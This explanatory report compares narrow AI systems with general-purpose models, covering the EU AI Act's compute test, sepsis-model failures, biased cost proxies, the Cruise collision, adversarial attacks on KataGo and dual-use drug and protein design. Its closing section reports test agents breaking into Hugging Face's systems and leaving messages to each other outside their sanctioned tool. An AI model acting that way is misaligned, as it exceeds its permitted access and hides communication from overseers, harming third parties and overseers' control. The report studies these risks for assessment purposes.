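# Narrow-purpose AI systems and general-purpose models: how the difference changes risk, testing and regulation

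## What makes an AI system narrow or general, and how to tell

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A narrow system can competently do one task or a small set of related tasks, such as reading number plates or predicting which customers will cancel a subscription. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, explain a tax form, translate a recipe and correct a computer program, and companies build it into many different products. The difference affects how a system can cause harm, what testers have to check and which laws apply. It can be hard to tell which kind of model a product uses, because a product that does only one job for its users may be built on either.

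Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that people call narrow systems "task-specific", "predictive" or "discriminative" and general ones "general-purpose" or "generative", with no clear consensus on the terms. "General" refers to the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier AI, meaning models at or near the state of the art, as a subset of general-purpose AI. A chess program that beats every human player is still narrow because it only plays chess, while a small language model that can write letters, summaries and code is general even if the results are only passable.

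Four systems serve as examples throughout. An automated driving system uses camera and radar data to control a car's steering and brakes on the roads, at the speeds and in the weather its developer has specified (its operational design domain). A network intrusion detector reads a company's network traffic records and scores each connection by how closely it resembles an attack. A general-purpose language model takes in text and produces text on almost any subject. The fourth example is that same language model after a security vendor has set it up to sort a customer's security alerts into urgent, routine and false. This is a single-task deployment, meaning that instructions, filters, permissions or further training restrict a general-purpose model to one job.

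### Two ways of training

Developers of task-specific models almost always use supervised learning, or training on labelled examples. For the intrusion detector, they might collect a million records of past connections and have analysts mark each one as an attack or as harmless. Each record becomes a row of numbers, such as how long the connection lasted and how many bytes it carried. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training program feeds in a row, compares the model's score with the analyst's label, adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap, and moves on to the next row. The labels fix the model's task, and the trained model can only turn that kind of row into that kind of score.

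General-purpose models start from self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels. Developers gather a very large body of text, hide part of it (in most current language models, the next word) and train the model to predict what they hid, so the hidden text serves as the answer. As Wang and colleagues point out, this is still training on a specific task. Hardly anyone wants that task's output for its own sake, but a model can only get good at predicting the next word of a chemistry answer, a French sentence and a Python function if its parameters come to capture something about chemistry, French and Python. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an internal representation that supports many tasks the model wasn't trained for, and they leave open whether it amounts to a grasp of meaning.

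The detector's labelled data is a written record of what its developers wanted it to do. The language model has no such record, so its developers and everyone else have to find out what it can do by trying it on different tasks.

After this first stage, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more selective set of examples. They may also adjust it to human ratings of its answers. Wang and colleagues hold that a general-purpose model fine-tuned for a prediction task is still a general-purpose model, because fine-tuning only modifies a working model and the internal representation is still there. That seems right as a default, but testing is needed to find out how much further training or pruning can remove abilities from a particular model.

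The training method is only a clue to generality. Some developers use self-supervision to build models for a single purpose. BERT, an early language model, was trained with self-supervision, yet it does not produce new, fluent text as people now expect generative AI to do.

### Models and systems

A model is one part of a product. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to see how people use the two terms. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, 43 of "AI model", and considerable confusion about the boundary between them. For today's neural networks, they propose defining the model as the trained parameters and the architecture (the layout of the calculation in which the parameters sit), and the system as the model plus other components, including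 an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

By this definition, the alert sorter is a system. It contains the language model, the vendor's written instructions, a filter that discards any output except the three permitted labels, a connection to the customer's alert queue and a screen for the analyst. The vendor may have made everything except the model.

Some real disputes have depended on whether the model or the system built around it was at fault. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that system-level components had drawn the material out. The complaint behind the Italian data protection authority's 2023 ban on ChatGPT instead concerned the model, GPT-3.5, and the personal data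 used to train it. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added system-level disclosures, though the data may well have stayed embedded in the model.

A system's narrowness can also come from either the model or the software around it. The intrusion detector is narrow because its model can only score connections, whatever software surrounds it. The alert sorter is narrow only because of the instructions and filter the vendor added, and someone with access to them could turn it into a translation service in an afternoon.

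### Three senses of narrow

A vendor that calls a product narrow may be describing what the model can do, what the provider intends it for, or what the system's permissions and connections allow it to do. (The provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market; the deployer uses it in its own work.) The four examples differ on these three points.

| Example | What the model can do | What the provider intends | What the system can reach |
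|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system | Drive | Driving within the operational design domain | Steering, brakes, throttle |
| Intrusion detector | Score connection records | Flagging attacks | An alert queue, sometimes a blocking rule |
| General-purpose language model | A wide range of tasks | Broad use, mostly unlisted | Whatever a deployer attaches |
| The same model as alert sorter | A wide range of tasks | Sorting security alerts | Reads alerts, writes one label |

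Capability is the hardest of the three to change, because changing it takes training. Intention is set out in documents. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a system's intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends it, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance of May 2026 under which the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as intended if the documents present a system as broadly applicable and do not exclude those uses. A new brochure can therefore change a system's intended purpose without changing its parameters. Permissions are even easier to change. An administrator who lets the alert sorter close network ports has widened what it can do to the customer's business, and may not think to tell anyone.

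A vendor can honestly call the alert sorter narrow in the second and third senses, but a reader may mistake this for a claim about the first.

### Five checks for an assessor

The quickest way to tell whether a system is narrow or general is to look at its inputs and outputs. The intrusion detector accepts a fixed row of numbers and returns one number. It cannot write an email, whatever the input, because it has no means of producing words. This is about as strong as evidence of narrowness gets. Accepting and producing free text suggests that a model is general, since a user can describe almost any task in words. A common mistake is to inspect the product's screen instead of the model. The alert sorter displays one of three labels, as a purpose-built classifier would, and you can tell that it uses a language model only from the specification of the call to the model or a log of its raw output.

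An assessor should next ask what the training examples were, who labelled them, what error the training reduced and, above all, whether training began from somebody else's model. "We trained it on two million alerts" could describe either a detector built from scratch or a fine-tuned language model. Wang and colleagues note that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how its original builders made it. So a vendor who can describe the last stage of training in detail but can say nothing about the first has probably built on a general-purpose model.

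The third check is to try the model on tasks outside its stated purpose. For the alert sorter, a tester could remove the vendor's instructions and filter, if the vendor allows it, and ask the model to summarize a lease, write a short program and do some arithmetic. Success is strong evidence that the model is general, but failure is weaker evidence that it is narrow, because the model may have refused a task it can do or may have needed a better-worded request.

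The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a 2022 proposal by Moës to classify systems by counting the tasks they can do. A system would be general-purpose if one could reasonably foresee it doing, for example, ten or more tasks from an official EU list without substantial modification. The list would be hard to write, because keeping in lane, parking and yielding to pedestrians could count as three tasks or as one.

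*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, measures abilities instead of using the list. It narrows 14 cognitive abilities from the psychological literature to four domains: attention and search; comprehension and composition; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Annotators grade how demanding each test question is in each domain, so a model's results show the level of difficulty it can handle. The assessor then combines the four results into one measure of generality.

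How an assessor combines the domain scores can determine whether a model counts as general. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.1 in quantitative reasoning (invented figures). The arithmetic mean is 0.70. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is 0.52. The harmonic mean, which is the most sensitive to low scores, is 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.5, the model is general on the first two measures but not on the third. Burden and colleagues consider all three means but do not prescribe one or set a pass mark. Their method therefore gives an assessor a disciplined way to gather evidence, but does not settle how well a model must perform to count as "competent".

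Fourth, narrow and general systems differ in how much work it takes to repurpose them. To turn the intrusion detector into a tool for spotting faulty welds, a developer would need new labelled examples and a new model, and the old model would be almost no help. Turning the alert sorter into a tool for sorting customer complaints takes only a new paragraph of instructions. Wang and colleagues note, however, that developers of task-specific models can sometimes adapt an existing model to a related task with a little new data (transfer learning), though for prediction tasks they more often find it simpler to rebuild. An assessor can ask the vendor's engineers how many examples and how many days a different job would take, a question they tend to answer more frankly than whether the system is general-purpose.

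The last check is to list the system's tools: credentials, connections to other software, internet access, and memory that persists between sessions. These mostly affect what the system can reach, but they also affect its capability. Burden and colleagues observe that the components around a model affect how it performs and hence how general it appears. For example, a language model that makes mistakes in long multiplication will get it right once it can run a calculator program. The Commission also distinguishes the model from the components around it when it describes AI agents (systems that carry out chains of actions with tools). In a passage that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes, the Commission explains that an agent will contain at least a general-purpose model and is a system because it will usually have some form of interface.

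The five checks will sometimes give conflicting results, and two findings deserve more weight than the others. A model is narrow if its outputs cannot express an answer to an unrelated task, regardless of how it was trained. One that has competently done several unrelated tasks is general, even if it is marketed as narrow. For cases in between, it is more accurate to record capability, intention and permissions separately than to choose a single label.

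### The European Union's definition and its compute test

The EU AI Act makes general-purpose models a legal category and places duties on their providers. Most of the Act applies to AI systems, while its general-purpose provisions apply to models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's first draft lacked these provisions and that the Council and the Parliament proposed them later.

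Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can go into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The article gives self-supervised training on large amounts of data as an included case, so such training is typical but not strictly required. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so selling a language model as an alert sorter does not make it any less general in law.

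The article gives developers no way to check a particular model, as the European Commission concedes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission judged a list of capabilities unworkable and chose the amount of computation used in training as a proxy, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. As an indication, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text, including computer code, or as audio), images from text, or video from text. The Commission favours language on the grounds that models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings so wide a range of abilities.

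For many language models the arithmetic is simple. Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out the corrections. Take a model with 3 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) = 1.08 × 10^23, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

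That estimate is eight per cent above the threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates within an error margin of 30 per cent, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 7.6 × 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^23, and the test doesn't settle whether the model is general-purpose. If the developer had stopped at 5 trillion tokens, the figure would have been 9 × 10^22, below the threshold, but the model would very likely have been about as general. An assessor with a result this close should instead test what the model can do.

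An assessor who knows what hardware was used but not the token count can estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. In the Commission's example, an image generator that used 200,000 chip-hours, at a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, required about 10^23 operations.

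Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. One of the Commission's anonymous examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training took 7.5 × 10^22 floating-point operations, which is below the guidelines' threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its 1.3 × 10^23 operations put it above the threshold. These results fit poorly with recital 98 of the Act, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, where legislators wrote that models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training should count as general. The recital appears to cover the larger model, which misses the guidelines' threshold, but not the smaller one, which meets it.

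The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model above the compute threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below the threshold still counts if it is general. Most of the Commission's examples of excluded models were trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. Models for transcribing speech, reading text aloud, generating music and making sound effects meet the criterion but are excluded because each does only one thing. Models for chess, video games, weather and physical systems do not meet the criterion because they produce neither language nor images from text. The Commission also treats models for sharpening and repairing images as meeting the criterion, which is odd because neither task obviously turns text into an image, but these models are excluded either way.

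The consultation draft had proposed a lower threshold of 10^22, and Freshfields, a law firm, expected the change to leave fewer models presumed to be covered. The Commission explained that the smaller models behind its first figure came from academic and non-profit groups and were for research only, so they were poor examples of what the Act should cover. The category is still large at the higher figure. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models with that much training compute and another 126 that possibly exceeded it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

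The Commission does not appear to have revised the criterion in the first seven months of 2026. At the start of May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offered only the version dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown, writing on 30 July 2026, still puts the threshold at 10^23. The firm dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another, but it describes the 2025 test, so a dating error is more likely than a new edition. The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the text and has said that benchmarks may one day play a part in it, so anyone classifying a model near the threshold should check the page again that day.

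### Borderline cases

The Commission names speech transcription in its exclusion, but the exclusion applies only if the model can do nothing else. The check on outputs alone would suggest that a transcription model is general, because it produces text. Under the check on outside tasks, a model that can only write down what it hears is narrow, however much compute went into it. But a developer can also build a transcriber by joining an audio component to a general-purpose language model. If the result can answer questions about a recording, translate it or draft a reply to the caller, the exclusion does not apply, even if the product offers only a "transcribe" button. Two transcription products with the same accuracy can therefore be classified differently, and an assessor has to test them on other tasks to tell which is narrow.

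Driving is a harder case of the same problem. Suppose a developer starts with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text together and can answer questions about pictures, and trains it further on driving footage until it outputs a path for the car. The intended purpose is narrow, and so are the connections, which run to the steering and brakes. Whether the model's capabilities are also narrow depends on what the developer did with the language output. If the finished model can still describe a photograph of a kitchen or explain a joke, it remains general-purpose under Wang and colleagues' reasoning, and the car uses it for a single task. If the developer removed the part that produces words and left only the part that produces paths, the model can no longer express an answer to any other task, and it also fails the language half of the Commission's criterion. Much of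 the original internal representation may still remain in the model. A developer who kept a copy of the removed part could perhaps restore the language abilities with little effort, so the check on repurposing needs particular care in this case.

Protein models are the hardest of the three to classify, because they are broad within one science and useless outside it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that handles a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. A user supplies what is known, such as part of a sequence or some keywords for the function, and the model fills in the rest, much as a language model fills in hidden words. ESM3 can generate new sequences, predict structures, work backwards from a structure to a sequence, annotate functions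 and help design a protein in repeated rounds, with little retraining between tasks.

Qureshi and colleagues find that the Act does not settle whether those five are distinct tasks or versions of one, or whether generality inside a single domain is enough to make a model general-purpose. Even the smallest version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, passes the threshold in recital 98. But the Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not general-purpose, because it generates no human language and closely fits the exclusion for models of "physical systems". Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way. They think this is a bad outcome because they believe such models could make some steps towards a biological weapon easier.

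They put the training compute of the smallest version at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, but that figure fits the largest version much better. By the Commission's formula, training the smallest version's 1.4 billion parameters on 771 billion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for each pass through the data, so reaching the published figure would take about 165 passes. The largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, would need between two and three. If the figure does belong to the largest version, the smallest, which anyone can download, probably fails the compute half of the criterion as well as the language half.

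On the five checks, ESM3 is narrow in its inputs and outputs, general in its training method, incapable outside biology and easy to repurpose within it. "Narrow" is the better single label because all its tasks concern proteins. An assessor who uses it should also list what the model can do with proteins, since readers couldn't work that out from the label.

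## How narrow systems cause harm

A narrow system can go wrong in only a few ways because it can do only a few things. The intrusion detector turns a connection record into a score, so it can miss an attack or flag harmless traffic. An assessor can list both failures before deployment and work out whom each would harm. These lists are similar even across industries. Wang and colleagues point out that tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all inform decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability.

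How much harm a failure can do depends on what people or machines do with the output. A false flag wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time if the detector only adds a line to the analyst's queue, but it could cut a hospital's laboratory off from its wards if the score triggers a rule that blocks traffic. In 2022 Toronto used a narrow system to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe for swimming. The developer claimed 90 per cent accuracy. The beaches stayed open on 64 per cent of the days when the water was unsafe, and officials never overrode the system, according to *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a briefing for legislators from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

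### Distribution shift: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to hospitals, released a model that gives every inpatient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every few minutes. Epic had developed the model using records from three health care organisations. Hundreds of hospitals then used it on their own patients, which created a risk of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

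A University of Michigan team ran Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 per cent) and raised alerts on 6,971 hospitalizations. Only about 12 per cent of the hospitalizations it flagged involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with the condition. The team also calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63.

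Distribution shift may not explain the whole gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted.

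The model's measured accuracy depends heavily on when its scores are taken. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covered 77,582 hospitalizations at the same medical centre. The model's AUROC was 0.87 for all scores up to discharge, but 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Early scores have less data behind them, which may account for part of the drop. But Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs recorded the doctors' own suspicions, in which case its scores partly repeated what the doctors already thought. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations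 using the same model in other workflows had published evidence that it benefited patients.

The COVID-19 pandemic shows shift more clearly, because the patients changed within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of inpatients fell by 35 per cent, yet daily sepsis alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but the researchers did not measure accuracy.

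Shift also occurs between places. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other illness in very sick people. A hospital that treats many such patients cannot expect the accuracy that another hospital measured.

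In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different kind of formula and which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The second version was better, but results still differed widely between sites. The threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. At those thresholds, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August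 2025.

### The wrong training target

A second problem is that developers often cannot measure what their customers care about, so they train the model on something they can measure and hope the two are correlated. Epic's billing codes are a mild example.

Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to choose whom to invite. Insurance databases record cost but not need, and sick people usually cost more, so the developer of one widely used algorithm trained it to predict each patient's future costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that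 threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. An algorithm that used predicted spending to measure need would therefore rank Black patients as less needy, even if it predicted spending correctly. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools like this to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

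The usual accuracy test would have missed this fault. As Wang and colleagues explain, evaluators of a task-specific system normally hold back part of the training data and check the model's predictions against the recorded outcomes. If the recorded outcome is cost, a model that predicts cost well passes. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they could also check the scores against records of diagnoses and laboratory results.

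The system's narrowness made the bias fairly easy to repair once researchers had found it. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic illness. On one measure, this cut the bias by 86 per cent.

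A prediction target can also mislead when every label is correct. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes how a hospital trained models on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients to identify those in most danger. One of the most accurate models recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients. Patients with asthma did die of pneumonia less often, but only because doctors considered them high-risk and gave them more care. Following the recommendation would have removed the care that lowered their death rate.

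### Unusual events: the Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet (six metres) with her trapped underneath, causing severe injuries.

Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out why. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the software correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact, and made its errors afterwards. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the woman fell out of view of the laser sensor that detects objects, and that the software classified a frontal impact as a side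 collision. After a side collision, the car was programmed to pull over to the kerb rather than stop immediately, and it did so at 7.7 miles per hour. The software also had the car's position wrong and failed to register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it takes the car out of traffic, but it is dangerous if somebody is under the car. A human driver who had just felt the impact would probably have got out to look, whereas the software was limited to responses its developers had prepared. Defining the operational design domain more carefully would not have helped much, since the collision happened on an ordinary city street. Anyone could have foreseen that a driverless car might injure a pedestrian, but to prevent the second injury, Cruise's engineers needed to foresee something like this particular chain of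 events, which was much harder.

Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents that Fortune (2024) describes. In several meetings, staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging, but they did not mention the dragging even when connection problems kept officials from seeing the video. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had failed to disclose this, as Cruise acknowledged in a statement.

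Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, criticised the company but concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm's conclusion was weakened in November 2024, when the US Department of Justice announced that Cruise had admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later, citing cost and competition. Because a provider's account of an incident may be false, an assessor who relies on one should also ask for the logs and video.

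### Adversarial weakness: KataGo

Some narrow systems, such as intrusion detectors, spam filters and fraud checks, face people who are trying to make them fail, which was not true in the cases so far. A system's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will do against such people, and the best demonstration comes from a board game.

KataGo is a program that plays Go far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games. It won by steering KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late, rather than by playing Go well. The attack still worked when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each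 move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, adding positions from the attacks to the program's training data. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* had left open how well such defences could work in the long run, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested them. A new attacker trained against the December 2023 version of KataGo won 65 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The developer added more positions in February 2024. Another attacker then beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, with KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move. The attackers again used rings, though of a different shape, and humans could easily have handled the positions correctly.

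The falling win rates suggest that the defence made attacks harder. But the developer still did not remove the weakness, even though he knew exactly what it was, had examples of it, and could train the program on as many more as he liked, advantages that few vendors of security software have.

The lost games of Go hurt nobody, and the researchers could practise against their own copy of KataGo for as long as they wanted. Real attackers may not be able to do the same, depending on the product they target. A criminal can practise against a detector if they can buy it or send it thousands of test messages without anyone noticing.

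### Narrow tools with catastrophic potential

The California committee contrasts the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems with the "speculative and remote" but possibly catastrophic risks of frontier models. The first phrase fairly describes the risks of hiring tools and sepsis alerts, but the contrast leaves out narrow systems that are dangerous when they do their one task well.

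Urbina and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known example in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They worked for a small company that used a model to propose new drug molecules. The software normally rewarded molecules for predicted usefulness against a disease and penalised them for predicted toxicity. For a conference on the security implications of new technology, they reversed the penalty so that the software favoured toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen cut-off, including known nerve agents and many molecules that were new to the researchers. The system was still just as narrow, because it proposed and scored molecules as before with a different aim.

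The 40,000 molecules were only predicted to be toxic. The researchers did not make any of them, and a model's predictions are least reliable for molecules unlike those in its training data. Some may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. The presence of known nerve agents among them is better evidence of danger, because it shows that the search could find molecules that really are deadly.

Biological design tools, which predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological structures, raise a similar concern. One example is the protein model ESM3. The US National Academies (2025), in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, judged that existing tools could help design toxins and other relatively simple molecules but could not design a new virus from scratch, partly for lack of suitable data. Six months later, King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages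 with genome language models*, reported using such tools to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of about 300 designs worked in the laboratory. This result suggests that the Academies' judgement may soon be out of date, but does not refute it, because the viruses do not infect people and the team started from a well-studied natural one.

Design tools can also weaken an existing safeguard. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues found that protein models could rewrite the sequences of known harmful proteins so that some of this software missed them. After its suppliers issued a fix, the software still missed about 3 per cent of the versions most likely to work. This too was a computer study,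 and the team did not make the proteins. Qureshi and colleagues argued in 2026 that the EU should regulate ESM3 because of risks like these.

The usual reply is that these tools are of little use without expert users and laboratories, because someone still has to choose the right problem, recognise the few good designs among many bad ones, obtain materials, make the substance and find a way to deliver it. There is good evidence for this. About 95 per cent of the designs King and colleagues produced failed, even though they are specialists with a well-equipped laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists and plenty of money, but still produced an impure agent. The attack killed more than a dozen people, and a purer agent could have killed many more.

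The need for expertise and a laboratory is a good answer to the fear that an untrained person could download a protein model and make a weapon, but it is a much weaker reason to leave these tools out of a risk assessment. Aum Shinrikyo also shows that experts sometimes want to do mass harm, and a tool that shortens the search for a deadly design is most useful to them. An assessor will often find such a tool in a pharmaceutical company or university, where users already have the expertise and a laboratory, so the remaining safeguards are controls on who uses the tool and what they can order or make. The need for expertise may also shrink if general-purpose models can supply some of it.

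At present, these tools probably have only a small chance of causing harm, but the harm could be very large in scale. This danger does not depend on the tools being general.

### Hazards to check in any narrow system

- The worst result of each type of wrong output, given what people or machines do with it, and how many sites would make the same mistake at once.
- Differences between the training data and the local cases, including how staff record them. A threshold from another site needs a fresh test.
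- What the training label actually recorded, who recorded it and when. If the label is a stand-in, an independent measure of the real goal is needed.
- Inputs that reveal what staff have already decided, and cases in which a necessary input is missing. The second Epic model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan this left out 30 per cent of sepsis cases.
- Every automatic response, including the supposedly safe ones, and what it would do if the system had misread the situation.
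- Who would gain from fooling the system, and whether they can practise on a copy.
- What the system would produce if someone reversed its aim, and who has the access, skill and equipment to use the result.

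## What generality adds to the risk

A general-purpose model can cause harm in many more ways than a narrow system. It may have abilities its developers don't know about, and people can misuse it in many fields. It can pursue an assigned goal by means nobody intended, and a flaw in it can appear in every product built on it. The evidence that models use unintended means became much stronger in the summer of 2026, when agents being tested attacked real organisations. The evidence for the other three risks is weaker.

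### Abilities discovered late

While learning to predict text, a model picks up abilities that nobody chose, and later training can add more. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The developers see the scores, but a large training run has too many attempts for people to read how the model earned each score.

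In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then searched millions of records of earlier training and tests, and in August it published a technical report on the incident that traced one of the agents' abilities back through training. OpenAI had taught its models to divide up work by sending messages through a collaboration tool. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another outside that tool, in a shared store of software packages. One agent that needed a protein database file left a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. OpenAI thinks this habit grew out of the training with the collaboration tool, although nobody had asked for it.

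In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI measured this only after the break-in.

Some OpenAI staff had seen parts of the behaviour earlier. An internal team noticed the notes in late May. On 27 June, responders to a security alert linked the activity to a cyber test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The ability could therefore be found, but the staff who watched agents use it did not recognise what it could lead to.

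The intrusion detector can also surprise its developers, for instance by scoring all traffic from one country as an attack, but the surprise is always a wrong score. With a general-purpose model, an assessor may not know what kind of harm to look for. Testing helps only partly, because a model can fail a test that it would pass with better instructions or tools.

### Misuse in many fields

Someone who misuses drug-discovery software gets a list of molecules, but the same person could ask a general-purpose model for help with a fraudulent letter, a computer virus or a laboratory procedure. A filter for biology questions does not stop fraud, so the model's provider has to guard against misuse in several fields, including some its staff may know little about.

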